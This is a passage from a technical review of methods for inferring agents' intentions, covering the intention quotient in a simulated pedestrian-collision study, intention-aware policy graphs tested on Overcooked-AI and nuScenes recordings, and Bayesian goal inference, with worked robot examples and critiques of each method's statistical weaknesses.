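| Opportunistic | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
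| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | non-intentional |

The opportunistic driver's scores differ slightly from those in the previous table, presumably because they come from a separate run. In the original episode, the three policies were too similar to tell apart with any confidence, but a single high-scope scenario was enough to separate them. Such scenarios typically have a drier road, no truck and a pedestrian who pays less attention to traffic. The opportunistic driver also behaves differently while the pedestrian is still far from crossing, because it waits for the pedestrian to become vulnerable.

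The reckless driver's quotient seems to settle at about 0.53, so a thousand more scenarios would probably leave the question of intent undecided. Because the driver's policy ignores the pedestrian's position, 0.53 is better read as roughly the score an indifferent driver would get on this street, just as a coin-tossing robot scores 0.40 for room B. Cano Córdoba and colleagues instead interpret it as weaker evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian, which might or might not be enough depending on the thresholds. With an upper threshold of 0.5, the method would have found intent in a driver that was not aiming at anyone.

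The study therefore shows that the scores can separate three policies designed to be different. The researchers made up both the policies and the collision trajectory. Cano Córdoba says a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of what each agent intended, but he left that comparison outside the thesis.

### Stopping at the first verdict

An investigator who checks the averages after every batch and stops at the first verdict is more likely to reach one by chance than an investigator who checks only once. Albers (2019), in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, simulated 10,000 experiments comparing two groups that did not differ. The simulated researcher added one measurement per group at a time and stopped as soon as the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level. Even with a cap of about 25 measurements per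 group, more than 25 per cent of the experiments ended in a false finding. Stopping this way also exaggerates the effect, because the researcher stops when the groups happen to look far apart.

The intention scores are less vulnerable to repeated checking. A significance test repeated without limit will eventually cross the 5 per cent line even if there is no effect, whereas an average quotient settles as scenarios are added. The danger is mainly in the early batches. Suppose an agent's long-run average quotient is 0.70, which should give no verdict. Suppose also that the scores for single scenarios are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 0.08, about the spread implied by the collision study. If the scope is high enough from the start, checking after every five scenarios would produce a finding of intent in about 9 per cent of investigations, mostly at the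 first check. A single check after 100 scenarios would almost never produce one.

In the collision study, the scope was too low for such an early verdict. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also plotted 100 scenarios for each driver, and the opportunistic and cautious drivers were still clearly distinguishable, so the stopping rule probably did no harm there.

Albers describes two remedies for ordinary experiments. Researchers can plan a few checks in advance and apply a stricter threshold at each. With two checks, after 50 and 100 measurements, a significance level of 0.029 at each keeps the overall rate of false findings at 5 per cent. Researchers can instead use a test designed for continuous checking, such as Abraham Wald's, which adds up how much better one hypothesis predicts each observation than the other does. Wald's test would not work directly on the quotient, because the quotient is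 not a probability of the evidence under any hypothesis.

A simpler remedy here would be for everyone to agree to use 100 scenarios in every case. The 20 added scenarios took 318 seconds to generate, or about 16 seconds each, so 100 would take under half an hour of computing per case.

A separate problem is that adding scenarios until the average scope reaches the threshold of 0.5 tests only the choice of scenarios, because the scope depends on the scenarios and the reference policies but not on the agent. The published average scope rises from 0.33 with 6 scenarios to 0.50 with 21, and reaches 0.64 in the reckless driver's run of 100. If the scenarios were independent draws from the same ranges with a long-run average near 0.64, the average after the first batch should already have been about 0.57. Perhaps the later batches favoured scenarios with a higher scope, which the method permits,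 or the researchers calculated the averages in a different way from the one they describe.

### Scenarios that end in the event

Every altered scenario must end in the event under investigation. This limits the method less than it may seem, because the quotient scores the policy rather than the run. Suppose the robot follows its charger, and an altered scenario puts the charger in room C. The run "junction 1, junction 2, room B" still qualifies as a scenario, because the robot could slip and end up in B. But the robot's policy in that scenario is "right, toward C", which scores only 0.05 for room B, so the method detects that the robot is no longer heading for B.

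The restriction can still distort the score by including states the agent would rarely visit. Suppose the charger is now in room A and the robot's policy is "left, toward B". The robot usually turns left and ends in A without reaching junction 2. In such a run, its quotient for B is 0.1. Including the only scenario that ends in B raises the quotient to 0.55, because that scenario goes through junction 2, where the robot would turn toward B.

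In the collision study, the positions and speeds are the same in every scenario, so each one ends in the same collision. The method assumes that the car made the same movements on, say, a dry road, and scores what the policy would choose at each point. A cautious policy might have braked on a dry road long before the last few states, but its decisions in those states still count. This could be a serious weakness for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because their choices tend to be least reliable in situations they rarely met in training. An investigator could instead run the policy from the start of each altered scenario and score the states it actually reaches, including those in runs where nobody gets hurt.

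### The ranges and the original episode

Whoever sets the ranges can strongly influence the result. If the truck stays where it was and the road remains slippery, the average scope may never reach 0.5, and the car's manufacturer avoids a verdict. If most scenarios have a dry road and a clear view, the scope rises quickly. Uniform sampling doesn't make the choice neutral, because there is no reason to think a truck blocks the view half the time on real streets. Any advance agreement on thresholds should therefore also cover the ranges, the number of scenarios and any preference for a high scope.

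Even with agreed ranges, the average may be a poor guide to the original episode. For example, a robot's policy might be "right, toward B" on a dry floor and "right, toward C" on a wet floor, because room C has a drying mat. In the original episode the floor was wet, and the robot turned toward C but slipped into B, so its quotient for B is 0.2. If we add one dry-floor scenario, where its quotient is 1, the average weighted by scope is 0.84, with an average scope of 0.5. This counts as evidence of intent to reach B, although the robot was trying to reach C in the original episode. The verdict also depends on the choice of average, since a plain average of the two quotients would be 0.6 and give no verdict.

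The original collision also has very little effect on the verdict about it. All 21 trajectories have the same length, so with weighting by scope the original accounts for 0.18 / (21 × 0.50), or 1.7 per cent, of the total weight. If its quotient had been 0 instead of 0.73, the average would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.83, or to 0.81 with plain averages. Either result would still have counted as evidence of intent.

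There is still a case for using the altered scenarios. The same policy controlled the car throughout, and an agent that steers toward pedestrians whenever it can is dangerous regardless of what happened in the original incident. The altered scenarios are evidence of what the policy tends to do, but using them to explain a particular act requires assuming that the policy was pursuing the same target in the original circumstances. An investigator can check this assumption by changing the circumstances gradually, for example by drying the road in small steps, and reporting the quotient at each step. If the quotient stays high throughout, including under the original conditions, the assumption is plausible. If it drops suddenly, as it would for the robot on the wet floor, the average is misleading.

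### Trained agents on the stand

Because those drivers were hand-written, they don't show whether altered scenarios can distinguish between agents that learned their behaviour. The closest test is *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team using a different method. They trained three simulated cars by Q-learning. They rewarded the "standard" car for speed but penalised it heavily for crashing, rewarded the "impatient" car only for speed, and rewarded the "pathological" car mainly for crashing. In the episode under investigation, another car signals a right turn but drives straight on, and the trained car enters the intersection without the right of way and collides with it. All three trained cars made the same move.

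The researchers translated each car's program into logical formulas and used an automated solver to answer questions about what the car would have done. When they allowed any turn signal, the standard car did not move in at least one case, while the other two always moved. When they also varied the other car's position, the pathological car sometimes waited, but the impatient car never did. These answers distinguished all three cars. Most answers took less than 20 seconds, but those involving a range of positions took two to five minutes.

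This method avoids several of the problems above. The solver covers every case in the range, so the investigator cannot stop sampling early and has no average to interpret. The method examines a single decision, so it needs no model of how the surroundings respond, and the altered scenario need not end in a crash. But the answers are only yes or no and don't measure how much the decision mattered. The investigator still chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, and decides when to stop. The tool also assumes that the program always makes the same decision in the same state, and Judson and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work.

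Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis still describes the pedestrian study as a "simple toy example" and lists the analysis of reinforcement-learning agents in harder settings as future work.

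## Estimating intentions from recorded trajectories

To compute the intention quotient, an investigator needs the agent's policy and a correct model of its environment, but someone outside the company that built the agent may have only recordings of what it did. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, estimate intentions from such recordings, without using the policy or the reward. Their score is the probability that the agent will go on to do what the investigator suspects it intends to do. Unlike the quotient, it does not compare the agent's results with what other policies would achieve.

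### From recordings to a policy graph

The investigator records the state and action at every step of many runs. Raw states are usually too detailed to count, because the same combination of positions and speeds may never recur. The investigator therefore writes a list of predicates, simple statements such as "the agent is holding an onion" or "the pot is empty", and treats all states that match on every predicate as one state.

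The next step is counting. If $N(s)$ is the number of recorded steps that start in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of those in which the agent took action $a$ and ended up in $s'$, the estimated probability of that transition is

$$\hat P(a,s'\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s)}$$

The policy graph has a node for each state and an arrow for each recorded transition, labelled with its action and probability. It also stores $P(s)$, the share of time the agent spent in each state.

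Suppose the investigator has recorded 1,000 runs of the robot with the policy "right, toward B", and exactly one turn in ten went wrong at each junction. The robot reached junction 2 in 900 runs and went on to B in 810 of them, so the investigator can estimate the probability of getting from junction 2 to B as 0.9 without being told how often turns fail.

In 2017, Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah used policy graphs to explain a robot's actions by its immediate circumstances. For example, the robot moves north when it has a part and is south of the delivery area. This explains when the robot moves north, but not what goal the move serves. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues added goals to the graph.

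### The fulfilment probability

The investigator has to propose the goals. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call a proposed goal a "desire" and define it as a set of states $S_d$ together with an action $a_d$ that the agent would want to take in those states. In a cooking game, a desire to serve soup consists of the states in which the agent holds soup at the serving hatch, plus the action of handing it over.

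A desire defined in this way is fulfilled as soon as the agent acts, whatever happens next. If the robot's desire were "at junction 2, turn toward B", it would fulfill that desire by turning toward B, even if it then slipped into C. To represent the desire to arrive in B, we can let $S_d$ contain only room B and let $a_d$ be stopping, which the robot always does there.

The score $I_d(s)$ is the probability that the agent, starting from state $s$, will at some point fulfil the desire. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call it the agent's intention, but "fulfilment probability" is a more literal name. It adds up the probabilities of all the paths τ that lead from $s$ to a state in $S_d$ without fulfilling the desire on the way, each multiplied by the probability that the agent then takes the desired action:

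$$I_d(s)=\sum_{\tau} P(a_d\mid \text{last state of }\tau)\,P(\tau),\qquad P(\tau)=\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

If the agent can go round in circles, there are infinitely many such paths, so the algorithm works backwards:

1. Set the score of every state to 0.
2. For each state in $S_d$, take the probability that the agent performs $a_d$ there, and add it to that state's score.
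3. For each state that can lead directly to the one just updated, multiply the amount just added by the probability of that transition, and add the result to the earlier state's score.
4. Repeat step 3 from each newly updated state, dropping any amount that falls below a cut-off, usually 0.0001.

For the robot, room B gets a score of 1, junction 2 gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and junction 1 gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These scores are the robot's reach probabilities for B, estimated here from counts. If the earlier state in step 3 is in $S_d$, the algorithm counts only the transitions in which the agent did something other than $a_d$. Without this rule, it would compute the expected number of fulfilments, which can exceed 1 when an agent can fulfil a desire repeatedly.

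The cut-off also makes the score depend on how long an agent waits before it acts. The formula has no deadline, so an agent that waits 1,000 steps on average should score 1, the same as an agent that acts at once. With a cut-off of 0.0001, the waiting agent scores about 0.9, because the algorithm drops the longest waits. An agent that waits 20,000 steps on average scores 0.

### The commitment threshold

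Someone who reads that an agent has a fulfilment probability of 0.1 for some goal may take this far too seriously. The investigator therefore chooses a commitment threshold $C$, and attributes an intention to the agent only in states where the fulfilment probability is at least $C$. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues then report two measures:

$$\text{share of time attributed}=\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C}P(s),\qquad \text{fulfilment rate}=\frac{\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C}I_d(s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C}P(s)}$$

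In this method, the share of time serves as a measure of how much of the behaviour is interpretable, and the fulfilment rate as a measure of how reliable the interpretations are. To cover several desires at once, the method uses the highest fulfilment probability in each state.

Raising the threshold usually increases the fulfilment rate but reduces the share of time for which an intention can be attributed to the agent. Counting only the two junctions, an investigator using a threshold of 0.5 would attribute an intention to reach B all of the time, with a fulfilment rate of 85 per cent. At a threshold of 0.85, only junction 2 qualifies, so the share of time drops to 47 per cent and the fulfilment rate rises to 90 per cent. An investigator with a long list of desires and a very low threshold could explain everything the agent did, but would often be wrong.

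The fulfilment rate is an undemanding measure because it averages only scores that have passed the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, no agent can have a rate below 50 per cent. The rate is also calculated from the same graph as the scores, so it is a prediction rather than a test. An investigator could test it by building the graph from half of the recorded runs and counting how often the attributed intentions came true in the other half.

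The graph can also answer questions about single actions. In *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025), Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues explain an action by how much it is expected to raise the fulfilment probability of an attributed desire:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,I_d(s')-I_d(s)$$

For the robot's right turn at junction 1, this is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. The score at junction 1 is already calculated for a robot that turns right there, so turning right cannot improve it on average. The same is true of any agent that always does the same thing in the same state. A second answer for such cases is the probability that the action leads to a state with a score at least as high, which is 0.9 here.

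### Two cooks in one kitchen

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents make onion soup. An agent can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Three onions must cook in a pot before one agent scoops the soup into a dish and takes it to the serving hatch. Only the delivery earns points, which both agents share.

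For each of five kitchen layouts, they trained two agents together using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also trained one agent to imitate human players and another, using PPO, to work with it. As a baseline, they paired a randomly acting agent with one of the PPO agents. They built the policy graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and tested three desires: putting the first onion into an empty pot, adding an onion to a pot already in use, and delivering soup.

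The Random 0 layout has a counter down the middle. The agent on one side has the pots and the serving hatch, and the other has to pass it onions and dishes. At a threshold of 0.5, the PPO agent with the pots had an attributed intention 77 per cent of the time, with a fulfilment rate of 91 per cent. Its partner had none, because it could reach neither the pots nor the hatch. The pair averaged 395 points, which they could not have done without the partner's help, so the partner's lack of attributed intentions reflects the choice of desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding a desire such as putting an onion on the counter.

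In Simple, a cramped kitchen with one pot, one agent in each pair mostly cooked and the other mostly delivered. The delivery agents had an attributed intention only about 15 per cent of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the episode. These pairs still averaged 388 and 251 points.

The graphs also revealed a training failure that was not apparent from the scores. In a third layout, the human-imitating agent and its partner averaged about 102 points, but the human-imitating agent was doing all the work. The partner, whose training had failed, never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the desires.

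### What the unexplained stretches revealed

An investigator can plot the fulfilment probabilities over a run and look for stretches where none passes the threshold, or where one stays high for a long time without fulfilment following. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did this for one run of the human-imitating agent's partner in Random 0.

Between steps 200 and 280, the agent had no attributed intention and looked aimless because the human-imitating agent kept sending it onions when it needed a dish. Both pots were full of soup, so the only useful thing left to do was to deliver it, which required a dish from the other side of the counter. According to the 2025 paper, the human-imitating agent's partner spent 80 per cent of its time in this layout waiting for supplies.

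From step 300 to the end, the agent stood next to the serving hatch holding soup but did not deliver it. It alternated between turning and trying to interact with an onion on the counter. This situation had never occurred in the recorded episodes, so the graph had no node for it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear of onions and was confused by seeing one while holding soup.

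Earlier, between steps 40 and 70, the agent had high scores for cooking in both pots, then used one, seemingly at random. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that the agent would do better with a consistent rule, such as favouring a pot that isn't cooking yet.

The measures flagged these stretches but did not explain them. In each case, people had to look at what was happening in the kitchen.

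### High scores without a goal

The random agent also had a high fulfilment rate. It had attributed intentions only in states where almost any sequence of moves would succeed, for instance because it was already in position, and it spent less than 0.1 per cent of its time in such states. To tell it apart from a trained agent, an investigator has to look at the share of time spent with attributed intentions as well as the fulfilment rate. But a low share does not prove that an agent acts randomly, because the competent partner in Random 0 had no attributed intentions.

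The coin-tossing robot shows the problem with using the score alone. From junction 2, it reaches B and C with probability 0.5 each, so at a threshold of 0.5 it counts as intending to reach B and also as intending to reach C. Estimates from real counts would rarely be exactly 0.5, but that makes little difference. If the record contains an odd number of visits to junction 2, more than half of them must have ended in B or more than half in C, so the robot always counts as intending to reach one of the rooms.

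On the intention quotient's scale, the committed robot's 0.9 at junction 2 is a perfect score, and the coin-tosser's 0.5 is halfway. Without the two ends of the scale, an investigator cannot tell a difficult goal from one the agent is neglecting. A robot doing its best to reach B on the wet floor would be attributed no intention, because its fulfilment probability at junction 1 is only 0.36. An agent that picks doors at random would get 0.9 in the corridor where nine doors in ten lead to the target room.

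Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, makes the same criticism from within the research group. She writes that the score "entangles the desirability and the feasibility" of the goal, and proposes comparing the score with a "potential intention", the highest fulfilment probability the agent could attain if it chose every action to achieve that goal. This is the upper end of the quotient's scale. The comparison would correct the result on the wet floor, where no robot could do better than 0.36, but not the one in the corridor, which still needs a comparison with a random policy.

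A recording may not contain enough information for any of these comparisons. If the robot always turns toward B, the policy graph has no arrow for turning toward C, so the highest probability of reaching C that the investigator can compute from the graph is 0.1, from the slips. The robot achieves exactly that, so it would appear to be doing its best to reach C. The more consistent an agent is, the less its recording reveals about the alternatives. In the 2025 paper, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reason about actions the agent never took, and suggest having a policy try them. That requires access to the environment, which their method was meant not to need.

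The random agent's share of time was presumably so low because of the cut-off. The formula sets no deadline, so an agent that moves around a kitchen at random should eventually deliver soup, and its fulfilment probability should be close to 1 almost everywhere. But if each of six equally likely actions leads to a different state, a path of six actions has a probability of about 0.00002, and the algorithm drops it. A trained agent's behaviour is concentrated on fewer paths, so the algorithm can follow them further back. The cut-off therefore acts as a hidden deadline that is stricter for erratic agents. It may also be part of the reason the waiting agents scored so low. Investigators should report how the share of time changes with the cut-off, just as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report how it changes with the threshold.

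### Errors from short records and poor descriptions

All the probabilities in a policy graph are estimates, and small samples can mislead. In ten visits to junction 2, a coin-tossing robot has a 17 per cent chance of ending up in B at least seven times. Hoeffding's inequality, which *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) applies to a related problem, gives a number of observations that is always enough. To estimate one probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing, it takes

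$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, this is 185 visits, and for an error of 0.05 it is 738.

A policy graph contains many probabilities, and any of them may be wrong. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) derives a requirement for estimating all the transitions between $m$ states accurately at once, by replacing $2/\delta$ in the formula with $2m^2/\delta$. With 200 states and an error of 0.05, each state needs about 2,860 visits. Even if the agent visited every state equally often, that would take nearly all of the 600,000 steps in 1,500 full-length Overcooked episodes. The requirement is conservative, but real agents visit some states thousands of times and others once. *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths* (2025)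 covers records of many separate runs. Under its bound on the combined error for one state's transitions, the number of visits needed also grows with the number of states.

Small errors in estimating the probability of each step compound along a path. If a goal takes ten steps and each succeeds with probability 0.95, the agent fulfils it with probability 0.60. If the investigator estimates 0.90 for each step, the result is 0.35, which falls below the threshold, and the investigator misses the intention.

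A state that never occurs in the record has no transitions to count. The estimator in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space* (2018) then treats every next state as equally likely, which is convenient for proofs but would add many impossible moves to a policy graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest using data from the recorded state that differs in the fewest predicates, and accept that this makes the estimate somewhat less reliable. For example, a cook with soup and a cook with an onion may differ in only one predicate, yet have quite different things to do next.

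A poor choice of predicates can distort the estimate more than a lack of data. Suppose the robot always heads for its charger, which is in room B on half of the days and in room C on the others. The robot then reaches B from junction 2 in half of its visits. Without a predicate that records where the charger is, it looks just like the coin-tosser, however much data is collected. With the predicate, its score for B is 0.9 on the days when the charger is there.

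Too much detail is also a problem. If the investigator adds the date and time to the description, no state recurs. Each recorded junction then leads to only one room, and every fulfilment probability is 0 or 1. If all three rooms are on the list of desires, the investigator would attribute an intention even to a coin-tossing robot all of the time, and would calculate a fulfilment rate of 100 per cent.

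A better check is to build a copy of the agent that chooses each action with the probabilities in the graph, and compare its score with the original's. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did this for their agents. The copy of the PPO agent with 77 per cent attributed intentions lost only about 20 of the pair's 395 points, so that graph is probably a fair summary. The copy of the human-imitating agent's partner in the same layout lost all of its 108 points, and recovered them only when the description included the other agent's position. However, the two intention measures for that agent were nearly the same under all the descriptions, so they did not reveal that some of the graphs had failed to capture its behaviour.

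Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also considered choosing the description that leaves the least uncertainty about the agent's next action, but rejected this as a sole criterion. Their example is an agent rewarded for going up at a green light and penalised for going up at a red one. Green is rare, so a description that groups green with yellow can leave less uncertainty on average than one that singles out green, even though the agent should go up only at green.

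### Recordings of real driving

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 830 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds and has 40 frames. The paper presents the results as explanations of an autonomous vehicle, but people drove the recorded cars, so the method was tested on human driving in real traffic rather than on a trained agent.

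They described each frame with eleven predicates, covering things like speed, position in the lane and whether there was a pedestrian ahead. Their list of desires included unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. At a threshold of 0.5, they found:

| Desire | Share of time attributed (%) | Fulfilment rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7 | 92.0 |
| Any safe desire | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2 | 85.9 |
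| Stop or brake for pedestrians at a crosswalk | 1.0 | 83.6 |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2 | 90.2 |

Most of the attributed time comes from keeping in lane, which is what cars do by default. There is little data on the rarer desires. The predicates allow 122,880 combinations, but the scenes contain only about 33,000 frames. One per cent of these is about 330 frames, many of them from the same few encounters.

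The stop-sign result follows largely from how the desire to ignore a stop sign is defined. A driver fulfils that desire by doing anything other than braking or stopping while moving near a sign. Someone who rolls toward the sign for half a second and then brakes has fulfilled both this desire and the desire to stop at the sign. The investigator would need to know how an ordinary careful driver scores before treating 90.2 per cent as evidence of recklessness.

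Gaps in the data produced other odd results. The maps don't include the colour of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues assumed that every light was red. Drivers did not brake in 16.4 per cent of the cases where the method attributed an intention to brake, probably because most of those lights were green. In the night scenes, the method never attributed an intention to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one, possibly because those scenes came from areas without stop signs. In one scene, the intention to change lanes appeared later than the lane change, and Montese and colleagues traced the delay to a lane divider missing from the map.

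In the same scene, another car cut in and the driver braked hard. The list of desires did not include avoiding a collision. The program's output attributed the braking to a desire to change lanes to the left, and gave braking a 20 per cent chance of raising the probability of fulfilling that desire by 0.008.

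## Comparing rival goals by their probability

The intention quotient and the fulfilment probability each score one suspected goal at a time, so several goals can score highly together. In Bayesian goal inference, the investigator lists the goals the agent might have, works out how likely the recorded actions are under each, and divides a total probability of 1 among them. One goal's probability can therefore rise only if the combined probability of the others falls.

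### Bayes' rule for an agent that makes mistakes

The investigator first gives each goal $g$ a prior probability $P(g)$, which states how likely the goal was before anyone watched the agent. Bayes' rule then multiplies it by the probability of each recorded action under that goal:

$$P(g\mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_n,a_n)=\frac{P(g)\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t,g)}{\sum_{g'}P(g')\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t,g')}$$

The result is the goal's posterior probability. The chance that a turn goes wrong is the same for every goal, so it cancels out of the formula.

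If we assumed that an agent always takes the best action for its goal, a single mistake would reduce the true goal's probability to zero. Most versions therefore use a softmax action model, in which better actions are more likely but none is impossible:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ for goal $g$. For the robot, we can use the highest probability of reaching the goal after taking that action. β is now the rationality parameter, not the discount factor. At β = 0 the agent picks actions at random, so they carry no information about its goal. As β grows, the agent becomes more likely to take the best action. Some papers instead use a "temperature", which is 1/β.

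### The robot's posterior

Suppose the candidate goals are rooms A, B and C, with equal priors, and β is 5. For a robot whose goal is B, turning right at junction 1 has a value of 0.81 and turning left has a value of 0.09, so it turns right with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × 0.72)) = 0.973. A robot whose goal is A cannot reach it from junction 2, so both turns have a value of 0 and each has probability 0.5.

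| Goal | Right at junction 1 | Toward B at junction 2 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.973 | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| A | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The right turn nearly eliminates A but leaves B and C level at about 0.50 each. The turn at junction 2 then separates them.

Unlike the quotient, the posterior depends on how common each goal is. If 98 in 100 robots of this make go to room C, one goes to A and one goes to B, the same two turns give B a posterior of only 0.36. The posterior also depends on what the record contains. If the record lists only states, the robot may have slipped into B, and B's posterior drops from 0.97 to 0.83.

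The softmax model also partly accounts for the scope of agency. On the wet floor, where turns succeed with probability 0.6, the two choices at junction 1 are worth 0.36 and 0.24 to a robot that wants B. An agent with β = 5 would often get such a close decision wrong, so the two turns are weaker evidence, and B's probability is only about 0.6. However, this assumes that the agent makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. If a robot always takes the larger entry in its table, however small the difference, the model understates the evidence.

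### Where the method came from

Psychologists developed this calculation as a theory of how people understand one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that an observer has a model of how agents act to achieve their goals, and inverts it to infer goals from actions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, tested several versions of this theory in two experiments, against judgements people made during an action and in retrospect. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) kept the name "inverse planning" in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, which presented the framework as an intuitive theory of intentional agents.

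In artificial intelligence, Miguel Ramírez and Hector Geffner developed a related approach in 2009 and 2010, using ordinary planning software. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an adapted version. For each goal, a planner finds the shortest plan from the start and the shortest plan that begins with the actions the agent has already taken. The goal's weight is $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the number of extra steps in the second plan. With β = 1, a goal whose second plan is two steps longer has a weight of 0.14. This method avoids computing the value of every action in every state, but it requires new plans for every goal at every step.

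Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over whole reward functions instead of goals. If each candidate reward function gives 1 for reaching a particular room and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to the robot's calculation above. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used Bayesian IRL in this form as a baseline.

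### The assumed rationality

With β = 1 instead of 5, the posterior is 0.56 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.19 for A. The robot made the same two turns, but the investigator now expects it to make more mistakes. β also has no meaning without the scale of $Q$. If the reward for reaching the room were 5 instead of 1, β = 1 would give the original posterior of 0.97 for B.

Researchers often choose β for reasons that have little to do with how reliably the agent acts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used 1 when testing the accuracy of Bayesian IRL, because it had done well in preliminary trials, and 5 when comparing the method with people, because the results were then closer to people's answers. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) tried temperatures from 0.0625 to 16 and kept the one whose results best matched human judgements.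 Matching human judgements is sensible for a theory of human observers, but an investigator of a trained agent needs a value that describes the agent. The investigator can estimate this value by fitting β to runs in which the agent's goal is known. When neither the goal nor β is known, different combinations of the two can fit the same behaviour.

The softmax model describes an agent's imperfection with a single number, which can capture only one kind. According to *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), the model can account for deviations that are not systematic. It does not capture an agent that deviates in the same way every time, such as one that always takes the scenic route or stops planning after three steps.

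The model can also favour a goal just because it is close. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, an agent starts moving towards all three gems it might want, and Bayesian IRL raises the probability of the nearest one. Discounting makes distant rewards small, so the model predicts that an agent with a distant goal will choose its first steps almost at random.

### The candidate list

If we add "B or C" to the list, with equal priors and β = 5, the posterior for B falls from 0.97 to 0.65. "B or C" has 0.33, and A and C share the rest. B is still about 55 times as probable as C, because adding a candidate leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. A goal's posterior is therefore meaningful only relative to the other goals on the list.

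A robot whose goal is "B or C" has no preference at junction 2, so it turns toward B half the time, while a robot whose goal is B does so almost always. One run can therefore make B at most twice as probable as "B or C", but five identical runs raise the probability of B to about 0.97. This is an advantage over the quotient, which gives both targets 1 however often the robot repeats the run. However, the calculation treats each run as a fresh choice. A trained robot with two equal entries in its table may always take whichever action comes first, and then the other four runs add no evidence.

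Adding a goal that predicts exactly the same actions as B splits B's probability evenly between the two. For example, if the floor of room B squeaks, adding "make the floor squeak" to the original three goals reduces B's probability from 0.97 to 0.49. The investigator could avoid this by giving the two goals a combined prior of one third, but would then have to decide which goals are variants of each other.

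Leaving out the true goal is worse. If the investigator lists only A and C, C gets 0.66, even though the robot turned away from it. Making the posteriors add up to 1 hides how badly both candidates fit, so the investigator should also report that the two turns had a probability of only 0.018 under C. This check would not catch every omission. If the robot had chosen its turns by tossing a coin and happened to make these two, B would still get 0.97 unless the list included the possibility that the robot had no goal.

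Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, tested both kinds of error. Their method learns from examples how agents move toward each goal, and scores the goals by how well those movements match the observed path. In a small simulated world with two goals, it ranked the right goal first 93 per cent of the time. Adding six irrelevant goals, away from the agent's path, reduced this to 75 per cent. The average probability of the leading goal also fell, from 0.91 to 0.60, so the user can at least see that the answer is less reliable.

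Anschel and Keren then removed the true goal, leaving three wrong ones. An older method, which tracks the agent with a separate filter for each goal, gave a wrong goal a probability of about 1 by the end of all 200 runs. WoRD gave its leading goal a probability of at least 0.9 in only 3 per cent of runs. They describe this as a shift toward uncertainty, but the leading goal's probability still averaged 0.80, well above the one third that an even split would give.

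### Inferring a goal from a failed attempt

Suppose an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, but it uses its only key on the first door and gets stuck. A person watching would probably guess that it wanted the blue gem and planned badly. It is hard to draw that conclusion with the softmax model, which assumes that the agent knows the value of each action and makes errors only when choosing among them.

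Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) models the agent's mistakes as planning mistakes. It assumes that the agent looks ahead through only a limited number of states, about 38 on average in the accuracy tests, and then follows the plan that leads to the most promising one. The agent plans again when it reaches that state or when something unexpected happens. The search is also slightly random. An agent that doesn't look far enough ahead may, for example, use up a key that it needs later.

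To infer the goal, SIPS runs many such imaginary agents alongside the real one:

1. Give each imaginary agent a goal drawn from the prior, usually ten agents per goal.
2. When a new observation arrives, extend an agent's plan only if the plan has run out or no longer fits the situation.
3. Increase the weight of the agents whose plans predicted the observation, and reduce the weight of the others.
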